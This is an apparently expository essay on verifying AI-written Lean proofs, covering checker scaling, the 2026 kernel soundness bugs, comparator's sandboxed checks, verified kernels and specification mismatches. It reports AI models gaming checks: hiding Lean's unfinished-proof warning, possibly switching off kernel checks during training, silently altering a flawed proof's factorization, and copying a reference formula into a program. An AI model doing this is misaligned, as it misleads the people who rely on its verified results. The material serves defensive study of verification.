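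A random sample of tests cannot replace the full suite. If a bug breaks only one test in a suite of 1,000, a 10% sample misses it 90% of the time. Sampling is reasonable for quick feedback, which is how Carlini's agents used it while building their C compiler, but a check used to accept or reject changes should include every test.

Another option is to make the checker faster. In *tsrs*, Schwenk (2026) reports that agents translated the TypeScript compiler into Rust and cut one company's type check from 80 seconds to 7. An agent that checks its code after each of 100 edits would wait about 12 minutes in total instead of 133. However, the new checker has to give the same results as the old one, or it will introduce new errors.

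### Very large proofs

The Fermat proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, compared with 2.5 million for Mathlib. A team of Claude agents wrote it in eleven days on Prove2Me, which gives each theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs, so a proof that relies on another theorem needs only that theorem's statement. The agents could therefore work on many theorems at once, and Prove2Me could check each proof before anyone had proved the results it relied on. Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer, found that the proof adds 60,475 files to Mathlib's 8,312, and that its files have a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 for Mathlib's.

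This made each check small but the whole proof larger than necessary. By Claude's own count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

Checking the parts of the proof separately did not show whether they fit together, so Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built the whole proof as a single project. A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory, or about 563 core-hours.

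Few mathematicians have such a machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Anthropic asked Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, to look at the code. His own computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

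External checkers recheck a proof without relying on Lean's own kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that the current approach to external checking does not scale to the largest new libraries. It did work once for the Fermat proof. Comparator replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and the external checker Nanoda accepted every declaration after small changes to make it faster.

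For each check, Lean exports the whole development and the external checker checks all of it, even if only one lemma has changed. Con-leche, a new checker that comes with Lean, checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The table applies that rate to the other libraries de Moura mentions.

| Library | Lines | Estimated time for a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million | 100 seconds |
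| Tau Ceti, an AI-written library | over 3 million | 2 minutes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | over 13 million | 9 minutes |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million | 33 minutes |
| Proposed libraries | over 1 billion | 11 hours |

These estimates are rough because two proofs of the same length can take very different amounts of work to check. They also leave out the export and assume the machine has enough memory, though export and memory may well be the tighter limits. Even so, an agent that changes a billion-line library every few minutes could not wait 11 hours for each check.

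De Moura names two remedies that Lean's developers are working on. One is a binary export format, which should be smaller and quicker to read than text. The other is incremental checking, in which an external checker keeps its earlier results and rechecks only what a change could affect. If an agent rewrites a lemma's proof without changing its statement, the checker need only recheck that lemma, because other proofs depend only on the statement. If the agent changes a definition, the checker must recheck everything that depends on it. The stored results would need as much protection as the checker, since an agent that could edit them could mark a false lemma as already checked.

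## Can a proof checker withstand an AI that looks for its flaws?

A soundness bug is an error in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction such as 0 = 1. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Lean's developers fixed eight between July and September of that year.

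The kernel's verdict depends on the kernel's own code, the compiler that turned that code into a program, and the runtime that manages the program's memory and does arithmetic on very large numbers. A fault in the compiler or runtime could make a correctly written kernel return a wrong verdict, and so could a fault in the computer's memory or processor. Some of this code comes from outside the Lean project, including GMP, a library for large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean has required a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound.

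The logic must also be free of contradictions, or even a perfect kernel would accept a proof of 0 = 1. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the related logic would therefore produce one in the set theory, and few mathematicians expect that.

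### Lean's checks, from the editor to `comparator`

The Lean manual describes four checks in order of strength. Each one also covers everything in the rows above it.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The imported libraries and their axioms |
| Listing axioms | Catches unfinished proofs and extra axioms in anything the theorem depends on | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
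| `lean4checker` | Catches theorems that entered Lean's records without a kernel check | The stored files, the machine and the notation in the statement |
| `comparator` with external checkers | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that only some of the checkers have | The sandbox, the user's own statement of the theorem and the absence of a bug that affects every checker |

When Lean builds a project, it stores the results in files. `lean4checker` reads these files and rechecks the proofs with Lean's kernel. It can also catch accidental errors in the way Lean handles imports or checks several proofs at once. But it doesn't verify that the files are well formed, so an attacker who corrupts them may get past it. Building a project also runs any code the project contains, and if that code takes control of the machine, no later check there can be trusted. Lean's manual still recommends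 running `lean4checker` automatically to deter simple attacks.

`comparator` works with two files. The user writes a challenge, which states the theorem, and the agent supplies a solution, which also contains the proof. Henrik Böving developed the tool at the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, and explained its steps in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025):

1. Compile the challenge.
2. Compile the solution in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the machine.
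3. Export the compiled solution as data, using a separate program that also runs in a sandbox.
4. Read the data and reject the solution if it uses an axiom the user hasn't allowed.
5. Check that the theorem in the solution matches the challenge, along with every definition the statement depends on.
6. Run the kernel on the exported proof.

Step 5 catches the file described earlier that made the plus sign mean multiplication and then proved 1 + 0 = 0. The plus sign still means addition in the challenge, so the two statements differ. Steps 2 and 3 keep the agent's code out of the process that gives the verdict, where it might otherwise make `comparator` report a pass.

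A check took Böving about 20 seconds on one processor core. He thought this was acceptable for a final verdict but too slow for training. Others in the discussion asked for a faster mode that would trust an existing copy of Mathlib. Böving was reluctant because he wanted a pass from the official tool to always mean the same thing.

`comparator` can also send the exported proof to nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves nanoda off, so a harness that copies this configuration relies on Lean's kernel alone.

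### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin reported that an AI given expert tips had found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Reports of bugs in Lean began in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already get a bad proof accepted in simpler ways. The bug did not affect `comparator`.

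On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture mentioned earlier, which he had produced with AI assistance. Under the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to a kernel bug on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported it.

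The false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's kernel was missing a check for nested inductive types, which are data types such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. Nanoda had that check but mishandled projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was already fixed in the current version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

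Lean's four checks would have caught this proof only if the user had enabled an up-to-date external checker. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the release notes for the fix, acknowledges that the bug could be exploited even through `comparator`, and advises users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda too. Updating a different checker, lean4lean, would not have helped at the time, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

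Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness problems, including the two from July, and the rest fix lesser faults or add precautions. Two of the five problems affected `comparator` when it ran without an external checker. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists three more bugs, which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models.

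| Fixed in | Found by | Part at fault | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel's check of one kind of definition | Not reported |
| July | Kumar, with AI assistance | Nested inductive types | Old version accepted the false proof |
| August | OpenAI | Three bugs, including one in the module system | Caught all three |
| September | OpenAI | Kernel's cache of earlier comparisons | Caught the false proofs |
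| September | OpenAI | Kernel's test for propositions | Accepted the false proof |
| September | OpenAI | Runtime's memory management | Unaffected |

These bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. Most can be reached only through metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file run its own code and send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects a suggestion to restrict this feature, because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or alter its memory. He thinks the kernel must reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process.

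Bugs that have been fixed in newer versions of Lean remain in the old ones. The Lean Kernel Arena runs the same tests on many checkers, and Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a false proof based on one of the 2026 bugs. The kernel from Lean 4.28 accepts it, while the current kernel and nanoda reject it. Anyone who keeps a training run on an old version so that its results stay comparable should therefore at least recheck the final proofs with a current kernel.

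### Do independent checkers earn their cost?

The Collatz disproof can be read as evidence for or against external checkers, and Paulson read it as evidence against them. To let another program check a proof, Lean has to build and store the whole proof as an object, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

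Paulson also argues that storing whole proofs as a safeguard led to the failure it was meant to guard against. Proof assistants that store whole proofs tend to build features such as inductive types and recursive functions into the kernel, where a mistake can make false statements provable. The alternative is to put a few basic axioms in the kernel and derive everything else from them. Paulson says this is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem. For people whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light and HOL4, proof assistants that work this way, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

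De Moura reached the opposite conclusion two days later. The disproof relied on separate bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. Nanoda had also caught every other kernel mistake OpenAI had found by then.

The evidence since then mostly supports de Moura, although nanoda's record is no longer perfect. Of the six soundness bugs that OpenAI reported in August and September, nanoda accepted a false proof based on one and caught or was unaffected by the other five. Its catches are the kind of case Paulson had not known of. But they came from a deliberate search, so they show that nanoda can catch a false proof, but not that anyone would have run it.

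A second checker gives less protection against an attacker than against accidental errors. An accidental error gets through only if the same proof triggers a bug in both checkers, but an attacker can look for a bug in each and write one proof that exploits both. Suppose each checker has a 20% chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find and use. If those chances are independent and the bugs can always be combined, the attacker has a 4% chance of getting past both checkers. That is a fifth of the risk with one checker, but still too high for anyone relying on a proof of a major theorem. Shared code raises the risk, as when lean4lean copied the kernel bug.

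Paulson's argument about what belongs in the kernel holds up better, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature he would keep out of it. Lean's developers have moved some way toward his view. Breitner wrote a tool called lean-inductive-models that can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and prove that the constructed versions obey the right rules. It also caught the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the September cache bug. Other work aims to simplify Lean's logic so that kernels are easier to write. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the worries about the theory of nested types, and that the risk lies in the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement them.

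Exporting a proof also helps when there is only one checker, because the proof can go to a program that the agent's code has never touched. De Moura considers this separation one of the main benefits of storing proofs. Milner's design, which Paulson favours, instead relies on the programming language to stop other code from creating theorems. That protection can fail if an agent's code runs in the same process and alters its memory.

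### Would an agent exploit a bug unasked?

Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz bug: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura's reason was that AIs are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

These views are compatible, because de Moura was describing what AIs can do and Breitner what he has seen them do on their own. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether trained models will start exploiting such bugs. Max is betting that they will, and argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and that companies have strong financial reasons to use it on theorem proving. Max adds that models may already have exploited such bugs, since it is unclear whether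 OpenAI was looking for all the bugs it reported. According to the release notes, the three September bugs came from adversarial testing, so they are unlikely to be examples of this.

Breitner's experience is reassuring about agents whose work people read, but less so about training, where a model makes far more attempts than anyone can inspect. The DeepSeek model mentioned earlier seemed to have found a way to hide Lean's warning about unfinished proofs. That is a milder case of the same problem, and it did not involve the kernel. Rute described another way a model could learn to cheat if training used only a fast, weak check. If the model learned that its proof had passed the tactics but failed in the kernel, it might switch off the kernel's check, and people might not notice if it did so rarely.

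### Checkers with proofs of their own

Testing can find bugs in a checker but can't show that none remain. Breitner therefore wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working for years on such a proof for lean4lean but hadn't finished it, and Breitner looked for a quicker route.

Breitner's first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, was a version of nanoda that justified each step as it went. It treated every type as a set and its values as members of that set. Whenever it simplified an expression, it had to prove that the old and new expressions meant the same thing. This would have given separate evidence for each accepted proof, with no need for a proof about the checker as a whole. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

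His next checker, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, which is empty exactly when the statement is false. A proof of 0 = 1 would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one.

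This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind most of the 2026 bugs, and it does so without slowing the checker down. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But the guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency.
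- The official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. This is partly circular, since con-leche exists because people had stopped trusting that kernel alone. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which reduces the risk.
- The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program do so correctly.

Breitner addressed the last assumption with con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that he made using AI. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime might make con-leche accept a false proof, but con-ron is unlikely to make the same error because it uses Rust's compiler and runtime. The two checkers are more independent than a second checker usually is from the first, because the algorithm they share has a proof and the parts without one come from different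 developers.

Lean 4.35, from October 2026, comes with four kernels besides the official one, named nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. The option `--paranoid` also runs the other four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. De Moura asks users to report any disagreement between kernels. Someone then has to investigate which kernel is wrong.

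In October, de Moura expected the lean4lean proof to be finished within a few months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed its theoretical part, but nobody had published the result. The proof would be useful even though con-leche is available, because lean4lean follows the official kernel's design much more closely. De Moura thinks completing the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug.

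In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people rushed to check it with con-leche, which Breitner had only just created. Four months earlier, the Collatz disproof had shown that an AI-assisted answer to a famous problem could pass Lean's kernel and still be false. A pass from con-leche made it much less likely that this had happened again.

### What remains trusted

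A kernel without bugs doesn't make the rest of Lean safe to trust. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that the security company Trail of Bits found while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For some inputs, the compiled function returned a different result from its definition in Lean's logic. That contradiction was enough for a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue check marks beside it.

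The Fermat "proof" relied on native evaluation, not on a flaw in the kernel. In native evaluation, Lean runs compiled code and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. For long calculations, this is much faster than having the kernel work through the definitions, but a bug in the compiler or in any function the calculation uses can make a false statement provable. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each such result as a separate axiom. Listing the axioms of the Fermat "proof" therefore showed an extra one, and a harness that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected it. Such a harness also rejects valid proofs that use native evaluation.

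Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes an earlier memory bug in the runtime, which affected code that proofs about Lean programs rely on without verifying.

The axiom list does not protect against a runtime bug that affects the kernel. The kernel is also a compiled program, and the memory bug fixed in September could make it accept a false proof without any native evaluation. Con-leche runs on the same runtime, so a similar bug could affect it despite its proof, but Con-ron and nanoda do not use that runtime. Running the checkers on different machines would also guard against a hardware fault, although none of the 2026 cases involved one.

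Many AI-written proofs have not yet been checked this way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 45%, or roughly 325, included some Lean code. Xena reported in November that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on those 325.

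## Does a checked proof show what people wanted shown?

Even a kernel with no bugs checks only the statement in the file, which may not be the one its author had in mind. Buzzard's post on Xena gives an example. With new variable names, it looks like this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks like that claim, but ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the code's statement is false. Lean still accepts the code because the code only defines the statement and doesn't prove it.

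Anyone who attempted a proof would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but types `x < 0` instead of `0 < x`. No natural number is below 0, so the condition never holds and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Its one-line proof would pass every kernel, and it would also pass `comparator` if the user's challenge file contained the same mistake.

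When people say that a result "is checked in Lean", they may mean any of three things:

- The kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement.
- The formal statement matches the claim people care about.
- The formal proof follows the written proof published with it.

Lean can establish only that its kernel has accepted a proof. A person or a model has to judge whether the formal statement and proof match the written ones.

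### What the Lean code states

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, reports that OpenAI's models worked for an average of three hours on each result in the company's release of 722 papers. Friedman objects that the problems counted as solved on the day of the release, well before mathematicians could check the solutions.

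Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code, somewhat fewer than the 45% of papers the same post mentions. For about 38 of the 290 (13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that result impressive, but it is not the conjecture.

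Three papers from the release have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, but this is weak evidence in Lean's favour, because more than half of the papers in the release had no Lean code.

For many theorems, reading the formal statement is enough to check that it says what people wanted. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error in the Fermat example. Liehr and colleagues write that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it, and they used a game to teach their own research community to read it. A language model gave players two Lean versions of a theorem, one from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and they had to find the error.

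A formal statement is much harder to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, even without a proof of the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case, except that the proof is finished. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Axiom's AI system proved it in Lean using Tau Ceti, the AI-written library mentioned earlier. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

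Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the argument works only for errors that make the theorem false. The theorem would still be true if the list included an extra group or if the definition of "simple" left some groups out.

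In December 2025, Rute argued in the Zulip Chat Archive that if Lean's users want to encourage outsiders to prove their claims with it, they need to give good guidance on how. Buzzard's post is one attempt at such guidance, with four questions to ask about a Lean project, starting with whether the statement matches the paper and whether the code compiles.

### The right statement of the wrong problem

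A formal statement can match the official problem exactly and still miss what people wanted to know. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes such a case from September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI published a proof that they can, along with Lean code.

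In OpenAI's proof, an external force acts on the fluid, as gravity does on a river. The official problem, written in 2000, has an option that allows this, so the proof settles the problem as stated. Most experts had been thinking about fluids with no external force. About two weeks later, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett, "The most important problem is unsolved."

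Not everyone considers the force a loophole. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach, pointed out that all known fluids are under some kind of external force. Comparing the Lean statement with the official problem could not have exposed this disagreement, because the official problem, which served as the specification, allowed the force.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raise a different objection to the same proof. They argue that a Lean check may give no confidence in the written proof it accompanies. Mathematical prose leaves things unsaid that a translator has to fill in, no program can always do this, and OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper.

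Their example of something left unsaid is a textbook that picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines s as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is trivial as long as r exists. But if the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no s and no r. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore gets s = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a proof that 4 = 4, even though the r in the original sentence doesn't exist.

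Bastounis and colleagues then prove that, for polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always determine whether s exists. This would be true even if the program could tell whether any other program will ever stop running (the halting problem, which is itself unsolvable). Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition gives even harder problems, without limit. So no translator can always return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

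The theorem applies only to a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible text. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to answer "I don't know". A translator can also make the hidden assumption explicit by writing "if s exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". That version is easy to prove for every polynomial, though one could object that the textbook asserted that s exists and the translation doesn't. Human translators have no known way around the limit either. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a mistake in any particular paper, and the case depends mostly on the mismatches Bastounis and colleagues found.

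The first example is a deliberately wrong proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

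OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean proof differ in at least two places. The first is a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which makes the Lean version weaker. The second is a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between two flows. Lean's also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, because the Lean proof splits up the integral differently and uses an inequality that brings in an extra derivative. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

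### Why the theorem survives the mismatch

These differences follow from how the agent works. It uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards the agent for following the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, the agent has to depart from it to succeed.

But a theorem needs only one valid proof. Barring a soundness bug, the kernel has checked every step from the axioms to the final statement. If those steps use the bound with m + 5 derivatives, then m + 5 derivatives are enough, and the theorem doesn't depend on whether the paper's sharper bound is right. Mistranslating an intermediate lemma can't make the theorem false, because later steps can use only the version proved in Lean. To undermine the theorem, a critic would have to find a fault in the final statement or in a definition it relies on. Bastounis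 and colleagues don't claim to have found one. They agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

The written argument for the lemma looks sound. It expands F into waves of different frequencies k, and solving the equation weakens the decay of the terms by one power of |k|. With four extra derivatives, the terms still shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies near a given size grows in proportion to that size, so the sum behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … and converges. The Lean code reached a summable bound through a more general lemma that needed one more derivative.

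The mismatch matters more to someone who wants to use the paper's lemma elsewhere. Lean has not checked the version with m + 4 derivatives, so the reader has to check it in the ordinary way. The mismatch also matters to anyone who reads proofs to understand why something is true. Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts that a certificate is no substitute for doubting a claim and becoming convinced of it. Bastounis and colleagues want written proofs that come with Lean code to get the same peer review as any other, which seems right. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to them by early December 2026.

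Models may be able to help with this review. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the discrepancies after a little over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and what they suspected, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would find in a whole paper or how many false alarms it would raise.

Their discussion of a project by Meta gives stronger evidence that mistranslation can do real damage. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one of these formalized statements without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the part on algebraic geometry had proved only what was already in Mathlib.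 The errors were in the statements, so the proofs established the wrong things. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but other AI models did most of the checking.

### A specification of sorting with something missing

With software, there is often no published theorem to compare a formal statement with. Someone has to write the specification from a description in ordinary language, and it is easy to leave something out. In Lean, the weak specification of sorting, which requires only ascending order, and the full one look like this:

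```
theorem weak (l : List Nat) :
    (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem full (l : List Nat) :
    (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

`Perm` also requires the output to be a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. A specification between the two looks complete but isn't, because it requires every number in the input to appear in the output, and vice versa, without counting how often.

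| Version of the function | Ascending only | Ascending, same numbers | Ascending, same numbers equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Drops repeated numbers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Always returns an empty list | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Returns the list unchanged | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An agent can produce a valid proof for every entry marked "passes" in this table. Lean can't detect that the specification is too weak, just as Dafny couldn't when Tan's model returned 0 for the Cowbell Packing task.

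### Comparing specifications with a reference

One remedy is to make the agent prove that its specification means the same as a trusted one. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides reference specifications in Lean for 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems. For each problem, a model has to write its own specification from the English description, without seeing the reference, and then prove the two equivalent. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

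An agent that submitted the weak specification of sorting couldn't prove it equivalent to the full one, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies only the weak one. The comparison also catches specifications that are too strict. The kernel checks the equivalence proof, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether two specifications look alike.

Thakur and colleagues also had to keep the answer out of their reference specifications. One problem asks whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum no greater than a given limit. When the specification stated this condition as a formula that Lean could run, GPT-4o copied the formula into its program, and the proof was trivial. They therefore wrote the references as logical conditions that can't simply be run. They left out a checksum problem where this wasn't possible, because any specification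 would have to describe the calculation itself.

None of the early 2025 models completed more than one of the 161 problems from start to finish. Claude 3.7 with a proof-search tool proved 14 programs correct, but it could rarely also prove its specification equivalent for the same problem. Proofs of equivalence were generally longer than proofs that a program was correct. These scores are surely out of date, given that Yao's GPT-5.4 agent solved nearly all of the Verina tasks in 2026. But that agent was given its specifications, so its results are only weak evidence of how well newer models write their own.

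The method's main limit is that someone must already have a correct specification. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review, or about 107 hours for all 161. That effort makes sense for a benchmark or a training set, but in ordinary use, a person with a trusted specification could just give it to the agent.

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, in *VeriBench*, use a softer comparison. Their 896 tasks give an agent a Python program to translate into Lean. The agent decides which theorems to state about it and tries to prove them. A language model then estimates how much of a set of reference theorems the agent's own theorems cover. The overall score is a geometric mean of five factors, each between 0 and 1:

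score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅)^(1/5)

Two of the five factors measure whether the agent's file compiles and whether its theorems have complete proofs. A third measures what share of the reference theorems the agent covered, and the other two check that the reference itself compiles and has valid proofs. An agent that covered 11% of the reference theorems and got full marks on everything else scores 0.64 with the geometric mean, compared with 0.82 with an ordinary average, so perfect proofs of empty theorems make up for less of the missing coverage.

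Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. None had coverage above 0.11, even with Lean's feedback, which suggests that choosing what to prove is at least as hard for agents as proving it. Miranda and colleagues call this a candidate explanation. The judge's marks correlated at 0.70 with those of five human raters, which is good but leaves a lot of room for error. An agent with low coverage may also have proved something useful that the reference leaves out.

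### Turning tests into theorems

Programmers have already written many of the properties they care about as property-based tests. Galois' *FVSpec* describes a benchmark built from 11,039 such tests in real Python projects. Three language-model agents turn each test into a Lean statement and leave `sorry` in place of the proof, for another model to fill in. For example, a test that checks a sorting function on generated lists becomes a theorem about how the function behaves on every list.

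The advantage of this approach is that the intent comes from someone who knew the program. But the translation can go wrong in new ways, because it has to describe Python's behaviour in Lean. For example, a Python list can contain both numbers and text, and sorting one raises an error. An ordinary Lean list has items of a single type, so a simple translation would leave that case out. Galois scores how faithfully each translation preserves the structure of its test, and the scores peak above 0.5. The scores can help filter out bad translations, but they can't establish that a particular theorem means the same as the test. The theorem also leaves out whatever the test left out, so if the programmer checked only that the output was in order, the result is the same weak specification as before.

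### Testing a formal model against the real program

Proofs about existing software usually concern a model of the program, written in the proof assistant's own language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, describe what it took to make such proofs meaningful for CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 handled each function in four steps:

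1. Copy the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and odd cases.
2. Run the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and fix the copy if they disagree.
3. State something that should always be true of the function and prove it, or prove that it is false.
4. Have a second agent compare the work with the original and try to break it.

One of the functions counts the numbers in a Python range. For example, the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the function should return 4. The Lean copy uses the same arithmetic as the C code, in which numbers that get too large wrap around to small ones. CPython also has a slower version of the function for very large numbers. The proof shows that both versions, and the code that chooses between them, always give the right count.

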